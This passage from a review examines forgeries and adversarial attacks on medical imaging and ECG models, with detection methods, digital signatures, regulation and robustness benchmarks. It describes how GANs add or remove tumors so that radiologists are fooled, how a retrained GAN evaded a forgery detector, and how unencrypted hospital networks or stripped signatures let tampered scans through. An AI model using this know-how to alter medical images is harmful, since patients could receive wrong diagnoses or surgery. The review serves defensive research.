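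They also did not ask radiologists whether the added tissue looked like cancer. Some of the 209 changed diagnoses could therefore have come from subtle features that the model relies on but a doctor would ignore. Those images would then have worked more like ordinary adversarial examples.

### What five radiologists learned from examples

Five breast radiologists then tried to spot the altered mammograms. They first looked at 100 images that they knew were real, and then at another 100 real ones without being told so. In the third session, they judged 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. The fourth session taught them with 100 real images, each shown beside its altered version and a picture of the difference, with no further explanation. They finished with 440 new images, half of them altered.

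| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes spotted, before → after teaching | Real images recognized, before → after | Overall accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

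Only Reader 3 clearly benefited from the teaching, spotting many more fakes while misjudging few additional real images. Reader 2 also spotted more fakes but mostly became more likely to call any image fake. The share this reader called fake rose from 51% to 65% for fakes and from 35% to 51% for real images, so the gap between the two narrowed slightly. Reader 1's accuracy barely improved on fakes and fell nine percentage points on real images.

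Reader 4 performed best throughout and barely changed. Reader 5, a radiology fellow, got worse and ended up labeling real images as fake more often than altered ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that education showed promise, but the average share of fakes spotted rose only from 46% to 49%, and average overall accuracy stayed at 64%.

Extra time did not seem to help either. In the last session, Reader 3 spent about nine seconds per image and Reader 2 about 18, yet Reader 3 was much more accurate. Lower resolution had mixed effects for the two radiologists who tried it. Before the teaching, Reader 1 spotted 61% of the low-resolution fakes, up from 29% at high resolution, but Reader 2 spotted 31%, down from 51%.

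False alarms would be a serious problem in a clinic. When all 100 images were real but the readers did not know it, three of the five readers recognized only 53% to 60% of them as real. In the final results, Reader 4 spotted 70% of fakes and flagged about 5% of real images. Even at those rates, if one mammogram in 10,000 had been altered, only about one alarm in 700 would be correct.

These numbers come from one diagnostic model and images shrunk from as many as 4,096 by 3,328 pixels. The readers judged whether images were real, not whether the patients had cancer. They also judged images in isolation, but radiologists in clinics can often compare a mammogram with earlier ones.

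### Radiologists diagnosing altered CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues trained CT-GAN on a public collection of 888 lung scans, then asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 complete scans without mentioning any tampering. The set contained 30 scans with cancer added, 30 with cancer removed, and 20 unaltered scans, 10 of them from patients with cancer. They also ran the same scans through a screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

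| Altered scans | Radiologist 1 (2 years) | Radiologist 2 (5 years) | Radiologist 3 (7 years) | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, diagnosed with cancer | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed, diagnosed as healthy | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists made only one mistake between them on the 20 unaltered scans, so their errors on the tampered scans did not come from carelessness. They agreed that a third of the patients with false tumors needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. Radiologist 2 reported some noise where the software had removed a tumor, but no one else reported anything odd.

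Mirsky and colleagues give the success rate for removals as 94% in one part of the article and 95.8% in another. The average across the radiologists is 90% when counted by patient, as in the table. They also write that the attack fooled the screening model completely, but the model still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumors they had tried to remove.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The warning helped somewhat with added tumors, but the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of those patients according to the article's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. For removed tumors, the figures are 87% and 90%. In the published counts, they identified only two of the 30 removals and reported five that had not happened.

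The team also tried a simpler forgery, pasting real tumors into ten healthy scans without a GAN. Radiologist 2 recognized all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumors cut across airways and had the wrong noise texture, while CT-GAN fits its tumors to the surrounding tissue.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would probably not change the results, because the three agreed closely on their diagnoses. But agreement among three people with at most seven years of experience is weak evidence of how specialists with twenty years would perform. The trial in which the radiologists were forewarned was also small, with only five scans of each kind.

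### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

CT-GAN repaints a small region, which suits a lung nodule but not a disease that spreads across the image. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) used a GAN to alter the whole image while keeping it recognizable as the same patient's. A separate classifier found the intended disease in 82.8% of chest X-rays altered to show an enlarged heart, 95.7% of those altered to show fluid around the lungs, and 100% of retinal photographs altered to show diabetic retinopathy. An identity classifier matched 88% to 95% of the altered images to the right patient.

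Three resident physicians in internal or general medicine, all experienced with chest X-rays, looked for enlarged hearts. Most of them saw the disease in 80% of the fake images, compared with 88% of the real images of it. They then tried to tell 50 fakes from 50 real images and scored 48%, 48% and 55%, about the same as guessing.

The test favored the forger, because Mangaokar and colleagues showed the doctors only images that a classifier had rated at least 80% likely to show the disease. They also sharpened blurred watermarks that might have revealed the fakes. A real attacker could take both steps, but the results don't apply to the GAN's average output. No doctors assessed the retinal fakes.

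A trained detector did far better than the doctors. MesoNet, a network designed to spot fake faces, reached 99.4% accuracy on X-rays and 98.1% on retinal photographs after training on real and altered images. Mangaokar and colleagues then added a second discriminator to their GAN, which judges the whole image instead of small patches, without using the detector's weights or outputs. Without retraining, the detector caught only 6% of the new X-ray fakes and 70% of the new retinal ones, compared with 99% of the earlier fakes of each type.

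The team also tried a detector trained only on real images, but its accuracy was just 60.1%. It relied on color statistics, so it could not work on X-rays.

### Finding a forged region in a CT scan

In a slice of 512 by 512 pixels, a forged square of 32 by 32 takes up only 0.4% of the area. An ordinary classifier that takes in the whole slice learns mostly from genuine tissue. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework*, divided the task:

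1. A small network examines one 32-by-32 window at a time, moving four pixels between windows, and estimates the probability that each contains forged tissue. Together, the estimates form a heatmap.
2. A second classifier judges the heatmap. Its input is a table of how often each pair of values occurs side by side, which helps it distinguish a compact bright spot from scattered errors.

They retrained CT-GAN from its published code and made 3,540 altered samples, 1,776 with large nodules added and 1,764 with nodules removed. These gave 35,400 slices, half of them real. On 1,200 test slices, the detector was 93.5% accurate. It caught 90.5% of the forged slices, and 96.3% of the slices it flagged were forged. The same small network reached only 65.8% accuracy on whole slices, so most of the gain came from the windows. XceptionNet, a larger standard network, reached 59.1% on whole slices and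 71.3% with windows.

Zhang and colleagues took five neighboring slices from each altered sample and picked the test slices at random, so the training data must have contained near-copies of many test slices. This probably inflates the 93.5%. Eight complete scans that were kept separate provide a fairer but very small test. In the six altered scans, the detector found all 11 forged regions that the article counts. In the two unaltered scans, it flagged one of 658 slices.

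The detector did not flag every slice of a forged region. In one scan with two added nodules, it caught only 15 of 62 altered slices. The method counts a region as found when the detector flags at least nine of ten consecutive slices. This rule suits forgeries that extend through many slices. Zhang and colleagues found fewer consecutive detections when the slices were farther apart.

The detector depends on the attacker using a GAN like the ones in its training data. Zhang and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy on images from CycleGAN, another common design, but they trained the detector on CycleGAN images for that test. They acknowledge that it does worse on GANs missing from the training set but give no figures. They also call their method the only one for detecting CT-GAN's forgeries, although *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) had already compared several machine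 learning methods for the same problem.

### Altering scans in advance

Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues (2024), in *MITS-GAN*, tried to make tampering easy to see. Their generator takes a CT slice and random noise and produces a protected slice that should look the same to a doctor. If CT-GAN later alters the protected slice, the forged square should contain obvious errors. The protection is in effect an adversarial perturbation aimed at the attacker's generator.

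During training, a copy of CT-GAN with fixed weights tampers with each protected slice. Training rewards the generator for protected slices that a discriminator can't tell from originals, and for a large squared difference between each protected slice and its tampered version. The article's formula has the wrong sign on this difference, so the generator would minimize it, but the text makes clear that training should maximize it.

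The team used the same 888 CT scans, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They compared their method with TAFIM, which protects photographs of faces, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Protected scans scored 0.983 against the originals, compared with 0.945 for TAFIM. After tampering, the forged square scored 0.740, compared with 0.866 for TAFIM, so CT-GAN's output differed more from the original tissue under the team's method.

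No radiologist looked at the results, so a lower score in the square doesn't prove that a radiologist would notice the tampering. Adding a tumor also changes the tissue in an unprotected scan, but Pasqualino and colleagues give no score for that case. They leave clinical validation to future work.

The protection may also alter scans more than "imperceptible" suggests. The typical error per pixel was 169 units. The article doesn't name the unit, but if the pixels use the usual CT range of about 4,096 values, the error is about 4% of that range. Ma and colleagues defeated medical classifiers with changes of 0.4%. A hospital would need to know whether the protection changes its own model's diagnoses, which the protection study did not test.

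MITS-GAN makes the strictest assumption of these defenses, that the attacker will use the same CT-GAN, with the same weights, that was used to train MITS-GAN. An attacker might retrain CT-GAN on protected scans, switch to another generator or try to filter out the protection first. Pasqualino and colleagues suggest adding the protection later, in the background, but this could leave scans unprotected in transit, which is when the CT-GAN team intercepted them in its hospital test. Mirsky and colleagues consider a digital signature added by the scanner the best way to detect tampering. A signature works regardless of which generator the attacker uses, provided the attacker cannot alter the scan before the scanner signs it.

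### Forgeries made with diffusion models

Attackers no longer have to train a GAN, because general image editors can now add or remove a lesion from written instructions. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, built a collection of 90,000 chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, a third real, a third with lesions added and a third with lesions removed. They used ten editors, including Nano-Banana, GPT-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, most of them based on diffusion. An AI model, not a radiologist, checked whether the trial edits looked anatomically plausible.

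Their detector is a language model that also takes images. It marks a suspicious region, describes what looks wrong and then gives a verdict. It was 99.2% accurate when its training data covered all ten editors. When four editors were left out of training, accuracy fell to 93.9%, and the share of real images it wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 7.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model given written guidance but no special training, was about 69% accurate.

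The test set included images from the six familiar editors as well as the four unfamiliar ones, so the 93.9% does not measure accuracy on unfamiliar editors alone. If all the additional errors on forgeries came from the four unfamiliar editors, the detector would have caught about 86% to 89% of their forgeries. That is still much better than the original Jekyll detector's performance on X-rays after a change to the GAN, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

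Detectors for CT scans face the same problem. *CTForensics* (2026) criticizes earlier work for not systematically testing detectors on unfamiliar CT generators. Its collection covers ten generators and reserves three diffusion models for testing. Those three create scans from text, so they test whether a detector can recognize an entirely artificial scan rather than a small forged region in a real one.

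In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for local forgeries on scans altered by one generator and tested it on scans altered by others. The generators included two GAN designs and a diffusion model. Like the two-stage detector, theirs examines small patches, but it learns how much weight to give each patch and each slice. On generators not used in training, it beat existing detectors by 9.1 points in AUC.

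Pontorno and colleagues also describe a detector called Back-in-Time Diffusion, which learns without labeled forgeries and flags tissue that a diffusion model reconstructs badly. It works well on added lesions but poorly on removals, because the filled-in tissue closely resembles healthy tissue. When Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on each kind of forgery separately, it was more accurate on removals (96.7%) than on additions (90.0%). It had learned traces specific to CT-GAN, which can be present even in tissue that looks healthy. A detector that looks for abnormal tissue depends less on knowing the attacker's generator, but it can miss a well-made removal.

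## Evidence from hospitals, devices and regulators

None of the studies discussed so far documents an adversarial attack on a medical model in everyday clinical use or names a clinical product with a GAN-based defense. Attacks would more likely appear in incident databases or reports of device malfunctions, and defenses in manufacturers' product documents, so their absence from the papers is weak evidence that they are absent from those records too.

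Ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals are well documented. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US regulator's guidance for manufacturers, cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the study whose attacks defeated five medical defenses, notes that more than 500 health care organizations reported data breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. These incidents show that intruders reach the systems that hold medical data, but not that anyone has altered an image to fool a model.

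Attacks on models may be rare, or hospitals may mistake them for ordinary model errors. Suppose that hospitals recognized and reported one attack in 100. There would still be a 37% chance of no reports after 100 attacks, and a 5% chance after 300. A lack of reports would then be good evidence against thousands of attacks but not against a few dozen. Nobody knows the reporting rate, however. If it were one in 10,000, even thousands of attacks could easily go unreported. A false tumor is more likely to be discovered, because a biopsy or second scan could contradict it, but the hospital might blame a mix-up.

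### A hospital test with permission

With the hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an intruder could reach CT scans in a working hospital. They scanned a medical dummy and confirmed that they could intercept and alter the images before a radiologist received them. They reported the weaknesses to the hospital's IT staff and its software supplier.

The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt traffic inside their imaging networks because "it is not common practice". The weakness therefore probably extended beyond the one hospital the team tested, although the test dates from 2019 or earlier and hospitals may have improved since.

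Most laboratory attacks assume access to the image, so this test fills in a missing step. Access may be enough for an attacker using CT-GAN, because its altered scans fooled radiologists and the attacker didn't need to know anything about a diagnostic model. An attacker using a faint perturbation also has to know something about the model. Levy and colleagues argue that this is a weaker barrier than it seems, because the model is usually part of a commercial product that an attacker could buy and study.

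The hospital test is evidence about access. It did not include a diagnostic model or a real patient's treatment, so the evidence about the effect on a diagnosis comes from separate experiments.

### Heart signals altered at the sensor

An attacker who can't reach the stored file might try to alter the signal while a device measures it. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues tried this on one healthy volunteer in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021). They added a small electrical signal to the output of a heart sensor, and a neural network then labeled each heartbeat as normal or as one of four other types.

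When the signal is live rather than stored, the attacker can't compute a perturbation for a heartbeat that hasn't happened yet, so the team prepared one short waveform in advance for each target label. Each waveform had to work on any type of beat, survive noise filtering, and stay small enough that the software wouldn't count it as an extra heartbeat.

Each trial lasted two minutes and included 40 attempts. The team ran ten trials with each waveform and ten without an attack. The live success rates below are the average number of additional false labels divided by 40.

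| Label the attack aimed for | Success on stored heartbeats | Additional false labels per live trial | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular | 65.4% | 4.8 | 12% |
| Ventricular | 56.2% | 3.1 | 8% |

The attack was five to seven times less successful on the live signal than on the stored data. Ono and colleagues suggest that electrical noise and errors in fitting the waveform to each beat may have weakened it. The heartbeats also differed, since the stored data included several abnormal types and the volunteer's beats should all have been normal.

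The supraventricular result is less certain than the ventricular one. The network labeled an average of 11.6 of the volunteer's beats per trial as supraventricular without an attack, compared with 16.4 during the attack. It never labeled a beat ventricular without an attack, so the 3.1 ventricular labels are easier to attribute to the waveform.

These figures count labels on single beats out of roughly 150 per trial. The study didn't test whether three to five false beats would change a doctor's diagnosis or treatment. Ono and colleagues concluded that the attack would need a hospital insider with access to the device and knowledge of the model. They also expected that a specialist looking at the recording could become suspicious because the added signal was prominent.

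ECG-ATK-GAN and the other heart-signal defenses were tested only against attacks on stored recordings, which may overstate the danger from an attack at the sensor. That concern doesn't apply to X-rays in a hospital archive, because an attacker who can edit the file directly can make exactly the change the attack requires.

### What the European Union requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. These systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must also include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples.

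Article 15 does not prescribe a method, so a manufacturer could choose adversarial training, a GAN purifier, digital signatures or something else, as long as the choice suits the circumstances and the risks. The article also sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. Manufacturers have to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to state its accuracy under attack.

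The EU Artificial Intelligence Act leaves measurement to the European Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the standards that will support them. The re-tests of DiffPure showed that a manufacturer free to choose its own test could report a figure twice as high as a competitor's for the same defense.

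The requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, which include the EU's rules on medical devices and on diagnostic tests of samples such as blood. Systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterward. Even without such changes, manufacturers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, which could affect some public hospitals.

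The requirements may change before then. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly only to products in Section A of its Annex I, and legislators decided to keep medical devices there, according to Team-NB, the European association of the bodies that certify medical devices. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device rules, would also move medical devices to Section B, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 15 would then no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission would instead have to write requirements for AI into the device rules. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, expects the revision of the device rules to be the main place where legislators settle how the two sets of law fit together.

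Even without that change, the Commission can limit some AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. By August 1, 2027, a year before the rules apply to devices, it must also publish guidelines on avoiding duplication. Team-NB warned that certification bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act and that the procedure might not begin until early 2027, which would leave them about a year and a half to prepare.

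### What the US regulator recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a device's security as part of its safety. Its cybersecurity guidance of February 3, 2026 covers any device that contains software, even if it doesn't connect to a network. The FDA recommends that manufacturers model likely threats, assess the risks, document the security architecture and test it. An appendix covers controls such as authentication, cryptography, data integrity and the logging of suspicious events.

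The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. But by US law, manufacturers of certain connected products, called cyber devices, must have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and must provide a list of the software components. None of the guidance's main headings concerns machine learning, although a threat model for a diagnostic network could include adversarial examples.

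A separate FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends how to manage AI devices throughout their lifecycle and how to apply to market them. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and the FDA put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI would be among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) had also asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, but the paper set no rules.

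A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to use a GAN, or any other particular defense, in either the United States or the European Union.

### Digital signatures as an alternative

Mirsky (2022), in *The Integrity of Medical AI*, argues that hospitals would get better protection from conventional security than from defenses based on algorithms that analyze the image. Levy and colleagues give two reasons. A hospital's imaging network is a closed system, so encryption and regular updates can keep attackers away from the images. The hospital also handles each image from the scanner to the diagnosis, which makes digital signatures practical:

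1. The scanner computes a short code, called a hash, from the image file.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key. The result is the signature, which the scanner stores with the image.
3. Before analyzing the image, the radiologist's workstation or the diagnostic software computes the hash again. It also decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key to recover the original hash.
4. If the two hashes differ, the file no longer matches what the scanner signed.

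Changing one pixel by one gray level changes an image's hash just as surely as adding a tumor does. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered image has the same hash as the original is about one in 10⁷⁷. An attacker who knows exactly how the system works still can't forge a signature without the private key, whereas informed attackers have evaded many learned defenses.

Signatures also avoid most of the false alarms that make detectors impractical when attacks are rare, because a patient's unusual anatomy can't cause a mismatch. Compressing or resizing an image can cause one, so any program with a good reason to change an image would have to check the old signature and add a new one.

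Signatures would also help against an extortion scheme that Mirsky and colleagues describe, in which a criminal alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. A hospital with signed images could find the altered scans itself, but would still need backups or new scans to replace them.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has a place for digital signatures. Some suppliers of image archives offered the feature in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive using it. Some scanners can also create signatures. Until all of them do, hospitals must decide how to handle unsigned images. If a hospital accepts them without further checks, an attacker can get an altered scan through by removing its signature.

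The case for signatures relies on a strong cryptographic guarantee and on hospital staff using signatures correctly, but neither study measured how often staff would mishandle keys, skip the check or override a warning in daily use. The guarantee also covers only changes made after signing. In the heart-signal experiment, the perturbation entered before the target device digitized the reading, so a device that signed its recordings would have signed the altered one. Similarly, a patch stuck to a patient's skin before a photograph would become part of a validly signed image.

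Insiders are a larger problem. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to internal threats. Signatures would reveal tampering by an employee who can edit the archive but can't use the scanner's key, though not by a technician who can sign any file. According to IR Insider's *When Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, researchers have proposed linking each signature to the technologist who took the image. This wouldn't prevent fraud, but investigators would know whom to question.

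The argument about closed networks is also weakest in the fraud cases that Finlayson and colleagues described, where the clinic itself sends the altered image to an insurer. A valid signature proves very little to the insurer if the clinic's staff can sign any image they like. Staff would have to alter the signal before or during the scan if the signing key never left the scanner and the scanner signed only what it had just recorded.

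A learned detector could cover some of the remaining cases. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day, 50 of them unsigned because they come from older machines, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 2%. Running it only on the unsigned scans would produce about one false alarm a day, compared with 20 if it ran on every scan. The hospital would still miss alterations by anyone able to sign scans, unless it also ran the detector on signed scans and accepted the extra false alarms.

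## Costs and untested areas reported by reviews and benchmarks

A learned defense takes computing time and can lower accuracy on unaltered scans. Adversarial training has the same drawbacks, but researchers have measured them on medical images under common conditions. Its results are therefore the obvious baseline for a GAN defense, although the reviews of the field don't make that comparison.

### How reviews treat GAN defenses

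Dong and colleagues list about 70 papers published between 2018 and 2024 on defending medical image models. They sort the defenses into adversarial training, detection, pre-processing (which includes purification), changes to a network's internal features, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. GANs are not a separate class, but two of the methods train a model on a generator's output. In one, PGD searches for a latent vector that produces a lung nodule the diagnostic model misses. In the other, a network generates perturbations for a model that reconstructs CT images. Dong and colleagues classify both as adversarial training but include neither in their benchmark, which tests other versions of adversarial training, most of them developed for everyday photographs.

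Dong and colleagues criticize researchers for testing defenses with their own settings and measures, which makes the results hard to compare. They don't grade individual papers, but they call for a shared benchmark with attacks tailored to each defense.

Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2021), in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*, reviewed 164 publications on GANs and adversarial training in cancer imaging. They assessed 16 promising studies using SynTRUST, a list of 26 measures that covers matters such as thoroughness and reproducibility, and found that the validation was generally rigorous. But SynTRUST assesses how well researchers validated synthetic images, and Osuala and colleagues define robustness as staying accurate when noise, resolution or contrast varies, which is a looser requirement than withstanding an attacker who picks the most damaging change.

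A more recent survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan, 2025), summarizes 13 studies of attacks and defenses. It describes none of the defenses as a GAN and mentions GANs mainly as tools for forging scans. By contrast, the review by Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues concentrates on GANs but covers computer security in general.

### What adversarial training achieves on medical images

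For their benchmark, Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 960 retinal photographs and tested them on the other 240 in the collection. They did the same with 2,750 images of skin lesions. For adversarial training, they used PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on a two-class diagnosis, with AutoAttack as the attack. MART and HAT are variants of PGD training.

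| Training | Retina, clean | Retina, 1/255 | Retina, 8/255 | Skin, clean | Skin, 1/255 | Skin, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 64.9% | 36.9% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 58.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 34.8% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 49.2% | 61.1% | 58.9% | 32.3% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 68.6% | 63.2% | 22.3% |

Adversarial training helps a great deal compared with no defense, but these are poor diagnostic models. At a perturbation size of 8/255, every adversarially trained model in the table was less accurate than a program that always gives the more common of two answers. Such a program would be right at least half the time, and no attack could change its answer. MART's retinal model looks the most robust largely because its accuracy was already low without an attack.

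On a harder task, grading retinal disease into four classes, a Wide-ResNet trained with HAT reached 61.2% accuracy on clean images and 43.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255. ResNet-18, a smaller network trained the same way, reached 1.7% under that attack. Size alone does not explain the difference, since MobileNetV2 is smaller still and kept 27.5%. Comparisons between a GAN defense and adversarial training therefore need to use the same network for both.

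Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. On a sample of 10,000 chest X-rays, an ordinary model had an AUC of 71.0%, which fell to 23.3% under a PGD attack at 1/255. A model trained against PGD at 4/255 had a clean AUC of 73.6% and an AUC of 65.9% under the same 1/255 attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that X-rays share so much anatomy that small perturbations add useful variety to the training data. A GAN defense that lowers clean accuracy on chest X-rays therefore compares poorly with adversarial training on that measure.

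The benchmark also covers attacks transferred from another network, the method Lockshin and colleagues used to test their tissue classifiers against FGSM. PGD examples made on MobileNetV2 with a budget of 8/255 reduced the ordinary two-class retinal model's accuracy to 10.4%. The PGD-trained model scored 55.8%, only three points below its accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training thus already resists transferred attacks well, so showing that a GAN defense also resists them is not enough to justify its drawbacks.

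In segmentation, PGD training kept most of the accuracy under attack. Dong and colleagues scored lung outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted and true areas match exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. An attack at 8/255 lowered an ordinary model's score from 0.988 to 0.246, while the PGD-trained model's score fell from 0.981 to 0.860.

They write that adversarial training can take dozens of times as long as ordinary training, but their own measurements show a smaller increase. Each pass took 53.5 seconds instead of 16.2 on the retinal images, and 155 seconds instead of 14.4 on the lung segmentation images. A full retinal run of 100 passes would take about an hour and a half on one data-center graphics processor. Lockshin and colleagues spent nearly nine days training two image-generating GANs, though on different hardware and data. Unlike purification, adversarial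 training does not add to the time a diagnosis takes.

### A comparison of networks on skin images

Neethunath and colleagues asked which network designs gain most from adversarial training, using 3,297 skin images labeled benign or malignant, 660 of them for testing. They trained with PGD at a budget of 2/255 and tested at 4/255. The last column shows results for two AutoAttack attacks combined.

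| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | FGSM, adversarial training | PGD, adversarial training | Two-attack test, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
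| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, lost about five points of accuracy on clean images but stayed usable under attack. It is the only network whose score in the last column beats the roughly 55% that would come from labeling every image benign.

Three of the other networks, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2, scored much higher under FGSM than on clean images, which suggests a fault because an attack should not make a model more accurate. After adversarial training, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 also had clean AUCs of 0.45 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that networks built for mobile devices are inherently hard to defend, but a fault in training or scoring could account for at least part of the gap.

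The ConvNeXt row shows no such signs, though it comes from a single training run. Neethunath and colleagues call their test the gold standard, but it used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the other two could have lowered the score but not raised it. With those reservations, a GAN defense would need to beat the ConvNeXt scores of about 82% on clean images and 74% at 4/255 on this collection. The attack used to test the GAN defense would have to target the whole system.

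### Lesions that a GAN adds or removes

Accuracy figures don't reveal whether a GAN has changed what an image shows. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) studied this problem in networks that translate one kind of brain MRI image (FLAIR) into another (T1), examining what happens when the training images contain too many or too few tumors.

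The training sets were built from 1,400 slices, with 300 kept for testing. For CycleGAN, which learns from unmatched collections of images, half of the FLAIR training slices always showed tumors, while the share of T1 slices with tumors varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. CycleGAN removed tumors from patients' images when no T1 training slice had one, and added tumors to images of healthy brains when every T1 slice did. A separate classifier found more tumors in the translated test images as the share of T1 training slices with tumors rose.

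The GAN objective itself can reward removing tumors from images, because it favors output whose distribution matches the T1 collection, regardless of which patient each image belongs to. If half of the input slices show tumors but only 10% of the T1 slices do, a generator that matched the collection perfectly would have to make at least 80% of the tumor slices look healthy.

CycleGAN has a safeguard, a second generator that translates each image back and a penalty on any difference from the original:

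|G_back(G(a)) − a|

Here a is the original image and G(a) is its translation. If the first generator erases a tumor, the second should fail to reconstruct the original image. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that the first generator can encode the information the second needs in the translated image. The tumor is then invisible in the translation but reappears in the reconstruction, so the penalty stays low.

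They also trained two other kinds of network on pairs of FLAIR and T1 slices showing the same tissue. A conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives both the original and the translation, gave steadier results than CycleGAN, but its pixel error still changed with the share of tumors. A network trained without a discriminator, only to minimize pixel error, was the least biased. It failed mainly when it had to translate tumors after training on none. The team trained each of the three designs at all eleven settings, for a total of 33 models.

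GAN purifiers differ in how prone they are to adding or removing lesions. APE-GAN is much more constrained than CycleGAN because most of the weight in its loss is on matching the clean original pixel by pixel. Defense-GAN can erase a lesion that its generator never learned to produce. The studies described here do not report how many lesions APE-GAN or Defense-GAN added or removed.

Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not read translated images directly without tools to verify them, but did not object to using the images as extra training data. Purification falls between these two uses because the image goes to a model rather than a doctor, but the result is a real patient's diagnosis.

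### Why similarity scores can miss the error

Developers often judge a reconstruction by its average pixel error, which gives a small lesion very little weight. A nodule of 10 by 10 pixels takes up 0.2% of a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, one reconstruction might be perfect except that it erases the nodule, changing each of those 100 pixels by 0.5, while another keeps the nodule but is off by 0.02 at every pixel.

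| Reconstruction | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule erased, everything else exact | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Nodule kept, every pixel off by 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |

The reconstruction that hides a possible cancer has one-twentieth the absolute error of the other. Squaring the errors gives large changes more weight, but the two reconstructions still have nearly equal error. Pixel error worked better for Cohen and colleagues because the tumors in their images were large.

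Running a diagnostic model on the reconstructions is a more direct check, but it is incomplete. For some patients shown by Cohen and colleagues, the classifier correctly labeled all 33 translated versions of the image, even though the tumor shrank in some and grew in others. That classifier was also only 80% accurate to begin with. Clean accuracy can also hide errors on rare findings, as it did with ECG-ATK-GAN's missed supraventricular beats. If a lesion appears in 1% of test patients and a purifier erases it every time, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

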